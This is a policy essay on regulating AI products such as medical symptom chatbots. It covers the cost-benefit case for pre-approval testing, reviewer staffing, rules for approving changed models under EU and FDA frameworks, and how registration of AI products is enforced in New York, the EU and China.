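Officials should refuse a product when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. A test helps only if its result could change that decision, and it is worth requiring if the benefit of better decisions outweighs the expense and delay of testing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a sound medical chatbot brings $2 million of net benefit over four years and a faulty one does $5 million of net harm. On these figures, officials should refuse any product with more than about a 29% chance of being faulty. Suppose also that a test costs $100,000 and takes six months, a delay that deprives patients of $250,000 in benefit for each sound product that eventually passes. The test catches 90% of faulty products but fails 10% of sound ones. The table compares two groups of 100 applications.

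| | 20 of 100 products are faulty | 2 of 100 products are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit if officials approve everything untested | $60 million | $186 million |
| Sound products that pass the test | 72 | About 88 |
| Faulty products that pass the test | 2 | 0.2 on average |
| Net benefit of the products that pass | $134 million | $175 million |
| Cost of testing and delay | $28 million | $32 million |
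| Net benefit with the test | $106 million | $143 million |

In the riskier group, the test adds $46 million. About 69% of the products that fail it are faulty, so officials are right to refuse them. In the safer group, only about 16% of the products that fail are faulty, and the average product that fails would still do more good than harm, so a sensible official would approve it anyway. Since the result should not change the decision in the safer group, requiring the test there would be a mistake even if it were free.

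Earlier checks can move a product from one group to the other. If half the medical chatbots built on a model had missed emergencies, a new one built on that model would deserve a demanding test, but a tool that only reminds patients of appointments would not.

The calculation also gives some support to the objection that approval causes delay. The people harmed by delay are harder to see than those harmed by a bad product, because they never learn that something could have helped them. Officials are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous chatbot than for delaying a good one, so they may ask for too many tests. For the riskier group above, the test would be worth requiring as long as the delay was less than about 21 months. With a longer delay, patients would do better if officials approved everything.

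Review times vary widely. The FDA took 285 days, from April 2025 to January 2026, to clear one version of an Aidoc triage program, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Another submission for the same product line, under a shorter procedure, took 38 days (*K253265 BriefCase-Triage*). Two examples are too few to estimate the average, but they show why an applicant would want a deadline.

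A legal deadline would limit only the time the regulator takes to decide. Since most of the work is in the experiments, firms would probably save more time if the regulator published its required tests well before they applied. The law also has to specify what happens when officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval would let through the difficult cases, which take longest to review. It would be safer to refund the fee and let the applicant ask a court to order a decision by a certain date.

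A regulator could also approve a product for limited use first. The FDA asked in its discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. The chatbot might begin in ten clinics with a nurse reading every conversation, which would produce realistic evidence while exposing few patients to harm.

However, companies that promise to supply evidence after approval need to face a penalty if they don't. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. A firm that did nothing would then lose the right to sell its product, and officials would not have to start a long fight to withdraw an approval.

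### How many reviewers

The cost of approval decisions also depends on how many reviewers they require. For illustration, if a full review takes 400 hours, a simple one takes 50, and a fifth of applications need a full review, the average review takes 120 hours. Reviewing 1,000 applications a year would then take 120,000 hours, or 80 reviewers who each spend 1,500 hours a year reviewing.

| Share needing a full review | Reviewers for 1,000 applications a year | Reviewers for 10,000 applications a year |
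|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 800 |
| 50% | 150 | 1,500 |
| 100% | 267 | 2,667 |

Managers, lawyers and technical staff might add a quarter to the headcount, bringing the totals in the top row to 100 and 1,000 people. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $20 million or $200 million a year, which is $20,000 per application in both cases. The FDA authorised 86 AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy Innolitics, a pace of about 340 a year. Handling 1,000 applications would be roughly three times its present volume of AI devices, and 10,000 about thirty times.

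A government can employ experts on this scale. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies had more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. But bank supervision is a long-established profession, and people who can judge both AI and medicine have attractive offers elsewhere. The FDA is already having difficulty hiring, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory professionals.

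A shortage of reviewers would quickly cause delays. If an authority hired enough staff to review 1,000 applications a year and received 2,000, it would have a backlog of 1,000 after one year, and the next applicant would wait another year. Estimates of the share of products that are high-risk vary widely, so a new authority should start with a narrow list of products and extend it as it hires. It could also send simple cases to accredited bodies, since raising the share of full reviews from a fifth to a half nearly doubles the staff it needs.

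### Newcomers and established firms

Approval can protect the companies that already have it. A large firm can spread the cost of a regulatory department over many products, and it learns from each application what officials want. Aidoc had 34 cleared 510(k) submissions between 2018 and 2026, so its next would be far easier to prepare than a start-up's first. This is more worrying if, as Carpenter and Ezell suspect, approval works better with fewer firms, because a regulator might then find a concentrated market convenient.

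Being early can also be a disadvantage. The first maker of a generative medical device will have to work out with officials what evidence is enough, and its competitors can then copy the answer. If the 510(k) route becomes available to them, they can also cite its device as the one theirs resembles. This is probably part of why companies are reluctant to go first. A regulator that wants new entrants should pay some of the cost of developing the first test, for example by building the set of emergency cases itself and letting every applicant use it.

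The recall data are not a reason to favour large companies on grounds of safety. Lee and colleagues found that publicly listed companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Listed companies may also sell more equipment and have more customers to notice faults, so the figures are not evidence that small firms make safer devices either.

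Besides lower fees and free advice, small firms could get permission to start selling to a few clinics, so they could earn some income while collecting the remaining evidence.

Businesses also warn that strict rules will send investment abroad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and let competitors overtake America. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the costs of regulation, but it is reasonable to warn about weak rules as well as strict ones, since weak rules can leave hospitals unsure which products to trust. Countries do not always compete by loosening their standards. European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that it later moved towards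 the American model.

### Political use of the veto

A government could use approval to reward friends and punish critics. Officials could delay a product by asking for one more study instead of openly refusing it. The incentive that makes approval effective adds to the danger, because a company that expects to need many future approvals has good reason to please whoever controls them. It may drop a lawsuit or change what its chatbot says about the government without being asked.

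Formal independence only partly protects a regulator from political pressure. RAPS noted news reports that the Trump administration might create two more executive posts at the FDA, possibly to gain more control over the agency. An elected government has a legitimate interest in a regulator's priorities, but not in deciding whether a particular company's chatbot recognises strokes. The law could leave individual decisions to career staff and require them to record any contact with politicians about an application.

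Published reasons would make favouritism easier to detect. Officials should have to explain approvals as well as refusals, since approving a favoured company's weak product may do more harm than delaying a critic's product. The law would need to specify what the explanation must contain. Almost half of the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues read omitted the design of the study behind the decision, so an outsider could not have told whether the agency had treated two similar devices alike.

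An applicant should also be able to appeal to a court. Judges are poorly placed to decide how many missed strokes are acceptable, but they can check whether officials applied the published criteria and had evidence for their conclusion. When Anthropic had to restrict two models in June 2026, the company said that the government's letter gave no specifics. A court would have little to review in a decision like that. A start-up could run out of money before a court hearing, so a faster review by an independent panel of clinicians and engineers, with a decision due in perhaps 60 days, would help it more. It could still go to court if it lost.

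## When a changed product needs a new approval

A regulator approves one version of a product, but AI products change often. The firm behind the symptom chatbot might edit its instructions every week. The developer that supplies the model through an API might also replace it, which would change the chatbot's answers even if the firm changed nothing. The firm would spend most of its time waiting if every change needed a new approval. But if no change needed one, it could win approval for a chatbot that gives careful answers and later sell a careless version under the same name.

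A firm that builds its product on another developer's model can't keep the approved version if the developer withdraws that model. Suppose the developer gives 60 days' warning. The FDA reviewed one Aidoc triage submission in 38 days, which would fit within that period, but took 285 days to review another. A chatbot firm facing the longer wait would have to switch off its product or run it unapproved for more than seven months.

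Waiting for approval can also be more dangerous than releasing an update without it. If an update fixes a security flaw that lets strangers read patients' messages, patients are safer getting it at once. Any rule on changes therefore needs an exception that lets firms make urgent repairs first and report them within a few days.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The European Commission's *Article 43* page says that the EU requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a system, even if only its current user will ever use it. The Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose that the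 provider assessed.

The new assessment may be fairly light. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, cites the EU's general guide to product rules, which does not require a firm to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change does not affect. For most listed uses, the provider also does the assessment itself. The maker of a CV-screening tool therefore decides whether its change is substantial and, if so, reassesses the product. The chatbot firm would usually have to satisfy an outside body, because its product is a medical device.

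It is often hard to say whether a change affects compliance. Article 3 covers a change only if compliance "is affected", while the preamble to the Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Almost any update to a language model may affect its accuracy, so the preamble's wording would cover far more updates than the article's. Article 3 is the binding text, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls its definition vague and says this creates uncertainty for companies that build on general-purpose models. The Commission must issue guidelines on the question, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page, and was still preparing them in June 2026.

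CERRE wants the guidelines to focus on whether a change adds functions that bring new risks, or significantly alters the system's performance, bias or robustness. It also suggests lists of changes that do and do not count, like those in the EU's guidance on medical software. One of its examples shows why officials can't judge a change by its technical size. An employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in a hiring tool, using the vendor's settings screen. The code and training data stay the same, but the tool now selects different people.

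In another example, the vendor replaces the model inside the hiring tool with a newer version that predicts much more or less accurately. Whether the tool then needs a new approval depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated the swap in its first assessment, which gives vendors a reason to write that assessment broadly. A statement such as "We may replace the model" should not be enough, because it gives an assessor nothing to test. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts only changes that the vendor has determined in advance and documented. A similar standard would suit replacement models.

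### How a deployer becomes a provider

The customer can change a product too. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which an EU deployer, or any other third party, becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- **Rebranding.** It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. A chain of clinics would do this if it offered the symptom chatbot as its own, although its contract with the firm could allocate the duties differently.
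- **Altering.** It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. In CERRE's example, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then feeds it attendance records so that it can also judge staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos.
- **Repurposing.** It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for example by building a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot.

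The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, and the clinic or retailer takes over the provider's duties. CERRE points out that the new provider does not appear to have a duty to tell the original one about the change. A firm could therefore keep sending updates to a clinic that had altered its chatbot, without either of them testing how the updates work with the alterations.

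The rule on repurposing works best when somebody clearly decides to change what a product is used for. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Staff in the hiring department use it to summarise CVs, and some later ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. Nobody decided to introduce a hiring tool, so it is hard to say when the company became a provider, or whether it did. A strict reading would make many ordinary employers providers, while a loose one would let them avoid the rules by never writing down what the assistant is for.

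If the chatbot firm fine-tunes its developer's model only slightly, it does not become the provider of a new model. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must make sure that such a change complies with the Act. If nobody updates the documentation, it will no longer accurately describe the model in the product.

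### Agreeing on changes in advance

American device makers can get some changes approved before they make them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises makers of AI devices to describe the changes they plan, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect the changes could have. The agency reviews this plan with the original application. The maker can then make the planned changes without another submission.

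The FDA's August 2025 guidance is not legally binding, as Knobbe Martens notes. It covers all three main routes to the American market. It also includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers work out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

For the symptom chatbot, a hypothetical plan might cover a move to a later version of the same developer's model:

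| Part of the plan | What the firm would write |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Replace the model with a later version from the same developer, and leave the chatbot's purpose and functions alone |
| Method | Run 300 stroke cases and 300 heart attack cases, and switch only if the chatbot misses none; use the new version in two clinics for a week while a nurse reads every conversation; keep the old version ready for as long as the developer supplies it |
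| Effect | The new version may write longer answers, so patients could overlook the instruction to call an ambulance; test whether they notice it |

The plan sets the tests that any new version must pass, so the firm can write it before the new model exists. It is therefore the most practical solution for routine updates, and the only one that would reliably fit within a 60-day notice period.

The tests still cover only the problems the firm knew to look for when it wrote them. A new model might be more inclined to agree with a patient who insists that his chest pain is indigestion, and tests with scripted patients who never argue would not reveal this. The firm also evaluates the results itself, so unless the plan requires it to send them to the regulator, officials may learn of a mistake only after patients have been harmed.

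A plan can also miss harm that an update causes in other products. CERRE gives the hypothetical case of a hospital with several connected AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its maker retrains it under a plan agreed in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those scores to monitor patients on the ward, and raises fewer alarms for patients with low scores. Because it was set up for the old scores, the second system may now overlook patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it and the retrained system passed its own tests. To catch this, the plan would have to require the firm to warn everyone whose software uses the retrained system's output.

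### Approval by similarity

A regulator could instead approve a changed product because it resembles one already approved. The FDA's 510(k) route works this way, and ControlAI's automatic approval would too. This takes little work because the applicant can rely on officials' earlier decision.

If each new product only has to resemble the one before it, small changes can add up until the latest has little in common with the first. Suppose a regulator treats a new chatbot as similar to its predecessor if it misses at most one more stroke in every 100. If the original misses one and each of the next nine versions misses one more than the last, the tenth version misses 10 in every 100 without any firm breaking the rule. The product's purpose can also shift gradually, from advising adults in staffed clinics to advising anyone at home.

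Generic drugs are also approved based on similarity, but regulators avoid this problem by comparing every generic with the original drug. According to Williams and colleagues, the maker of a generic must show that it is equivalent to the brand-name drug, and the FDA requires evidence that the two have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. Williams and colleagues suggest that a firm could similarly be required to show that a modified model meets the original's safety benchmarks, or an agreed standard, before offering it.

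A fixed standard would stop a chain of chatbots from drifting, but a chatbot has nothing like an active ingredient that a laboratory can measure. Officials would need test results to know whether two chatbots were similar, and much of the saving would disappear. Checking for similarity also wouldn't catch faults in the original. If the first approved chatbot did badly with patients who speak poor English, every later one could do the same and still pass.

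### Approving only the change

Aviation regulators review changes to an aircraft separately from its original design. Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft commercially, the design needs a type certificate. A company that later wants to modify the aircraft, for example by adding winglets (upturned wing tips that save fuel), applies for a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues stress that this certificate covers the new part's effect on the whole aircraft as well as the part itself.

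The amount of scrutiny depends on the change. Aviation regulators distinguish minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on things like weight, strength or reliability, from major ones. They may require a new type certificate for a change as extensive as a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software. Drug regulators in the EU and Britain make a similar distinction after approval. A company can make a small manufacturing change by notifying them, but needs their agreement before making a change that could affect safety or quality.

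This approach would place a lighter burden on a clinic than Article 25 does. Under EU law, a clinic that substantially modifies the chatbot becomes responsible for the whole system. Under the aviation approach, it would have to show only that its addition was safe and that the rest of the chatbot still worked, though it would still need information from the firm to do so.

Approving a change separately from the original product works only if officials can tell which parts of the product it affects. A firm that adds a sentence to a chatbot's instructions has to test how it alters answers to unrelated questions, because nobody can calculate the effect the way an engineer can calculate the extra load that a winglet puts on a wing. Changes can also interfere with one another. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and officials who compared each change only with the original product would have examined none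 of those pairs.

### Five changes to the clinic chatbot

The three solutions give different answers for the changes that the chatbot firm is most likely to make:

| Change | Plan agreed in advance | Similarity | Separate approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model | Covered if the plan lists it and the chatbot passes the tests | Probably passes, even if many answers differ | Repeats most medical tests, because the model affects every answer |
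| Another developer's model | Covered only if the plan names the model and includes evidence from its developer | May pass, because the purpose is the same | Repeats the medical tests and checks the new developer's licence and evidence |
| Rewritten prompt | Covered for changes of wording | Probably passes | Notification for small edits; review if the edit alters emergency advice |
| Ability to book prescriptions | Normally outside the plan | Should fail, because the original only gave advice | Tests the booking and its effect on the advice |
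| Children's version | Normally outside the plan | May pass, because the software is almost the same | Needs new medical evidence but can reuse evidence on security |

Under the EU's definition, the booking function and the children's version would be substantial changes unless the firm had planned for them in its first assessment, because both go beyond the chatbot's declared purpose of advising adults about symptoms. Whether the other three changes are substantial depends on what the firm planned and whether they affect compliance.

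The children's version shows that the size of a change can be a poor guide to its risk. The firm might need to alter only a few words of its instructions to the model, whereas a new model replaces almost everything that produces the answers. But a fever that is harmless in an adult can be an emergency in a newborn, so the firm's evidence about adults is of little use. China's requirement to move up to a full filing would not apply to this change, because the model stays the same.

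The booking function is the strongest candidate for separate approval, if officials also look at how it works with the rest of the product. A patient with chest pain might ask the chatbot to renew his heartburn medicine. The chatbot could book the renewal correctly and never ask about the pain. Testing the booking and the advice separately would miss this failure.

A regulator could sensibly combine these solutions. A plan agreed in advance suits new versions of the model and routine edits to the prompt. It could also cover a switch to another developer's model if the firm has already tested that model as a backup. The booking function should need separate approval, and the children's version should need a new application that reuses whatever evidence still applies. Similarity alone is not enough to justify any of these changes, but it could help officials decide which tests the firm may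 skip.

The firm may want to try a change on real patients before it applies for approval. Software companies often give a new version to a few randomly chosen users and compare the results. CERRE notes that EU law leaves it unclear whether such a test is research or already puts a modified product into service. High-risk systems do have a regulated route for such trials, which requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the consent of the people taking part. The amending law of July 2026, in the text published by the Council of the EU, opens this route to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The chatbot firm could use this route to test the children's version with a few families.

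### Six updates a year and 2,000 products

A single developer can create a lot of work for a regulator if every model update requires a decision about every product that runs on the model. If 2,000 registered products run on one developer's model and the developer updates it six times a year, officials would have to make 12,000 decisions a year.

The table below compares two ways of reviewing updates. All its figures are invented, including the 400-hour full review and 1,500-hour working year taken from the earlier staffing estimate. Under the shared method, officials spend 2,000 hours examining the developer's tests of each update. Every deployer then runs a short set of tests on its own product, and an official spends two hours checking the results.

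| | Full review of every product | Shared test and short checks |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the developer's tests | – | 6 × 2,000 = 12,000 hours |
| Examining the products | 12,000 × 400 = 4.8 million hours | 12,000 × 2 = 24,000 hours |
| Total | 4.8 million hours | 36,000 hours |
| Reviewers | 3,200 | 24 |
| Yearly cost, with a quarter more staff for support, at $200,000 each | $800 million | $6 million |

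Full reviews would also come too late. If each took six months, the developer would have issued three more updates by the time officials approved the first.

The saving depends heavily on how many products fail the short check. If 5% fail, officials have to do 600 full reviews a year. That takes 240,000 hours, or 160 more reviewers, and brings the total cost to $46 million. This is still less than 6% of the cost of reviewing everything, but a regulator that hired only 24 people would soon have a long queue. An update that disrupted many products would be worse, because all the failures would arrive in the same week.

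A short check catches large faults much better than small ones. If the chatbot firm ran 50 stroke cases, a version that missed 10% of strokes would have about a 0.5% chance of passing without a miss (0.9⁵⁰), while a version that missed 1% would have about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰). Extra scripted cases are cheap. At $30 per million output tokens, 300 conversations with 2,000 tokens of answers each would cost about $18 in output. The firm can run many cases and the check can still be quick for officials, as long as software can recognise whether the chatbot told the patient to call an ambulance.

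### Small changes that add up

Even with 300 cases, a check on each update could miss a slow decline. Suppose the chatbot at first misses 0.5% of strokes and each update adds 0.2 percentage points. No single check is likely to reveal such a small difference, but after 12 updates over two years the chatbot misses 2.9%, nearly six times the rate when officials approved it.

The AI Act does not make clear whether a series of updates can together count as a substantial modification. The European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a substantial modification as "a modification or a series of modifications". The final Act refers only to "a change", so a provider could argue that it may assess each update separately.

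CERRE proposes that the Commission's AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Its paper, which drew on support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others, mostly argues for leaving routine updates alone. CERRE accepts that reassessment would add to firms' burdens, but even a regime that is lenient about individual updates needs some protection against gradual decline.

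The reassessment should compare the product with the standard it met when officials first approved it. Comparing it only with last year's version would let small changes add up, as they can in a chain of similar devices. If a fifth of the 2,000 products needed a full review and the rest a simple 50-hour review, reassessing all of them every year would take 160 reviewers. Spreading the work over three years would reduce that to about 53, but the declining chatbot could be missing 4.1% of strokes by its first reassessment.

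## Finding and stopping unregistered products

A firm that never registers its product avoids the tests, reviews and reassessments that come after registration. A product register therefore works only if most firms come forward and officials can find the ones that don't.

### New York's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, post the results online, and tell applicants about the tools. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

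That autumn, 155 Cornell University students looked for these disclosures from 391 employers for the study *Null Compliance* (2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers about anything missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Most of the 391 employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

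These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. Employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with nothing on its website might also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or send its notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider can count the employers that comply with the law but not those that violate it, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

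Some employers probably did hide bad results. The published audits contained 386 comparisons of how often a tool favoured different groups, and only nine fell below the 80% warning threshold in federal guidance. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so employers with the most biased tools had the strongest reason to withhold their audits. A register that published every test result could also lead firms to hide bad results, so it may be better for them to give the most damaging details to the regulator in confidence.

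City officials were not much better at finding violations. The state Comptroller audited their work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The city relied on complaints to find other cases, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Officials had particular trouble when an employer had disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

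A register could avoid part of this problem by requiring every firm in a listed field to file either an entry or a signed statement explaining why its product is exempt, as EU providers must do for systems that perform only minor tasks. An official who found an unlisted CV-screening tool in use could penalise the firm for filing nothing, without first proving how much weight a recruiter gave to the tool's rankings.

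### Registers of the government's own systems

Governments' registers of the AI systems they use themselves have also been incomplete, although these systems should be easier to list. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the public algorithm register. Britain had published just 33 algorithmic transparency records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them.

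These registers have since grown, but their growth does not show how much is still missing. New York City's government said its March 2026 report documented a record number of algorithmic tools, but City & State (2026) reported that a state audit of the city's use of AI raised concerns about the city's reliance on agencies to report their own tools.

The Dutch auditors could measure the gap because they made a separate count. A regulator of private products could do the same with a random survey of clinics, employers and lenders. Suppose a register holds 2,000 products, and a survey finds 500 covered products in use, of which 300 are registered. The register is then about 60% complete, and the market contains roughly 3,300 covered products. The true number of products would probably be higher, because products that surveyors miss are also likely to be unregistered.

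### Who could refuse an unregistered product

Officials cannot inspect every product, but most products depend on other companies that could ask for a registration number:

| Who checks | What they can see | What they would have to verify | Whom they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through its API | The customer's account, its instructions to the model and the text of requests | That the number is genuine and matches the use | Products on downloaded models; customers who buy access through a reseller |
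| Cloud host | Who pays and how much computing they use | The customer's identity and its declaration of what the product does | Firms with their own machines |
| App store | The app, its description and its publisher | A number, or a reason for not having one | Websites and software sold directly to businesses |
| Public or corporate buyer | The contract, the intended use and often a demonstration | That the entry covers this version and this use | Consumer products; tools that staff adopt on their own |
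| Insurer | What the applicant discloses, and later any claims | That the entry exists before the policy starts | Firms that buy no insurance |

Software can quickly confirm that a registration number exists. It is harder to tell whether the number belongs to the product using it, since a firm could register a wellness diary and use its number for a symptom chatbot. It is harder still to decide whether a product without a number should have one. Every company in the table would face the same uncertainty as the students in New York unless exempt products also carried proof of their exemption.

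The developer is well placed to notice a mismatch, because the instructions a symptom chatbot sends to the model usually reveal its purpose. But a developer that questioned its customers would lose some of them to developers that didn't, so the duty to ask would have to apply to every developer. A cloud host knows much less about the product and could learn more only by reading its customers' data. It would mainly be useful for carrying out an order once officials had identified an illegal product.

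The clinic itself is probably the most dependable check on whether its chatbot is registered. It knows how it will use the product, it signs a contract, and it has a reputation and licence to protect. A hospital group could require registration in its standard terms and check each new version against the register. These steps would not stop a nurse from consulting an unregistered chatbot on her own phone.

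Insurers could refuse to cover a firm until it registers, but they should not be able to reject a later claim because the firm had not registered. That would leave the patient with a claim against a firm that could not pay.

### China's app stores and the 2026 campaign

China's January 2023 rules on synthetic media already place duties on app stores as well as on the companies that supply the technology (Latham & Watkins, *China's New AI Regulations*, 2023). Article 13 requires a store to verify an app's safety assessment and filing, and to refuse, warn, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 also require stores to ask each publisher whether its app generates content with AI, so a publisher has to lie to avoid the check.

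The stores seem to have applied these duties unevenly until the regulator pressed them during its 2026 campaign against misuse of AI. The campaign began on 30 April and was due to last four months, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). In the first phase, Huawei added a dedicated review of filings and content labels to its app store, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). By September, the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had tightened their vetting and were rechecking apps they already carried, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Rechecking matters because a publisher can add a chatbot to an app that had no AI when the store first accepted it.

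Officials also ran their own searches for unregistered products. Beijing's internet office combined the platforms' own checks with regular patrols, technical screening and tips. The national regulator opened a channel for public complaints, and Guangdong's office added on-site supervision and summoned companies for formal talks.

Officials dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps in the second phase, which concentrated on harmful content. The first phase's total of 14,000 products covers every kind of violation, including weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, and the regulator gave no separate figure for missing filings or registrations. Neither total is therefore a count of unregistered products. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) says the products were removed, but the regulator's word, 处置, means only that it took action,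 which can be milder than removal. In an earlier case involving unlabelled content, officials summoned the operators of a batch of apps and set deadlines for corrections, and some apps were removed from stores or shut down (MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025)).

China's 2025 campaign put unfiled and unregistered products first on its list of problems. Shanghai took down about 2,700 noncompliant AI agents within a few weeks, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). That total doesn't show how many were unregistered, because the city's internet office was pursuing six kinds of violation at once, including unauthorised voice cloning and tools that undress people in photographs.

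In its 2025 notice, the regulator also faulted registered services in medicine and finance for lacking safeguards suited to their field, which had led to problems such as "AI prescribing" (translated in Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China Launches Special Campaign*, 2025). An app store that checks only for a registration number would let all of these products through.

### Closing the market or fining the firm

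McKernon and colleagues, who proposed a national register of frontier models, would rely first on a rule that businesses may use only registered models, and second on fines against developers. The rule would leave an unregistered model with few customers. They call it "injunctive action", although an injunction is normally a court order to do or stop doing something. They compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities and American employers verify that their staff may work in the country.

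Their main reason is that a government with few inspectors can still enforce such a rule, because thousands of buyers do the checking. They point to the American tax authority, whose enforcement depends on how many auditors it can afford. Fines are also difficult to set, since an amount that would ruin a small academic team would not deter a large developer. They therefore want fines on developers to depend mainly on turnover. The rule on buyers also needs penalties, so their scheme keeps fines and extends them to buyers, who are easier to find.

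The EU relies more on its authorities. Under Article 83 of the AI Act, a national authority that finds an unregistered high-risk system must first tell the provider to register it. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it recalled or withdrawn. Failing to register can also bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. There is no record yet of how well this works, because the main duties for high-risk systems have not started.

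An invented example shows why a fine may not be enough. Suppose the chatbot firm has a turnover of €1 million, would have to spend €20,000 to comply, and faces a maximum fine of €30,000. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine is €3,000. The fine alone would make compliance worthwhile only if that chance rose above two-thirds. But if clinics that account for half its sales refuse to buy an unregistered chatbot, the firm loses €500,000 in revenue even if no official finds out. Having to withdraw the product would also cost the firm more than the fine, but that too depends on someone finding the product.

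European lawmakers could combine the two approaches with little added burden. The AI Act already requires importers and distributors to check that a high-risk system carries the EU's conformity marking and has the right documents. Neither they nor private organisations using the system have to look it up in the database. Requiring them to do so would give sellers and buyers a reason to look for missing entries.

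Cautious buyers might then refuse harmless products that have no number because they are exempt from registration. McKernon and colleagues suggest waiting six to twelve months before applying the rule, so that buyers can learn how to check. They would also let developers show that their models do not have to be registered. A short certificate of exemption would do this for products. Where clinics already depend on an unregistered chatbot, a deadline to register is usually a better first step than immediate withdrawal, unless officials have evidence that the chatbot is dangerous.

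### Three hard cases

Some products never go through these checks. A firm can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so the model's developer doesn't see the requests and no app store reviews the product. If the firm sells the product to clinics, they can still ask for a registration number, and a patient or former employee can report the firm. Calling the service a private test would not necessarily exempt it from registration. Han Kun (2023) warned that under China's 2023 Measures, a test version with enough users may count as a service to the public, as may a tool sold to businesses that use it to serve their own customers.

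If a firm uses a model only internally, regulators can enforce registration only where the law covers internal tools and someone has access to the workplace. A labour inspector, for example, could find a CV-screening program at a large employer. A criminal group that uses a program at home to write fraudulent messages would not register it, and nobody is likely to find it.

A foreign website is easier to find but harder to stop. China's Measures cover foreign services offered to the public in mainland China, and the regulator can have other agencies block those that break the rules. The AI Act also applies to foreign providers that put systems on the EU market, and those with high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU. A website that ignores both laws may have no office or assets that regulators can reach. Officials could still stop domestic clinics from buying its service,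 and a licensed developer could cut it off if it used that developer's model. Patients could still visit the site unless the state blocked it, and many people know how to get around a block. The power to block websites is also easy to abuse, so using it would require a court's approval and evidence of serious danger.

The last case is software that an AI agent writes for a single user. A patient might ask a coding agent for a program that tells her whether her symptoms are urgent, and use it that evening. A product register cannot cover this program because it has no seller, launch or second user, and a sensible exemption for personal use would exclude it anyway. But the coding agent is itself a product, so the register can cover it, and its developer can test how it responds to requests for medical software.

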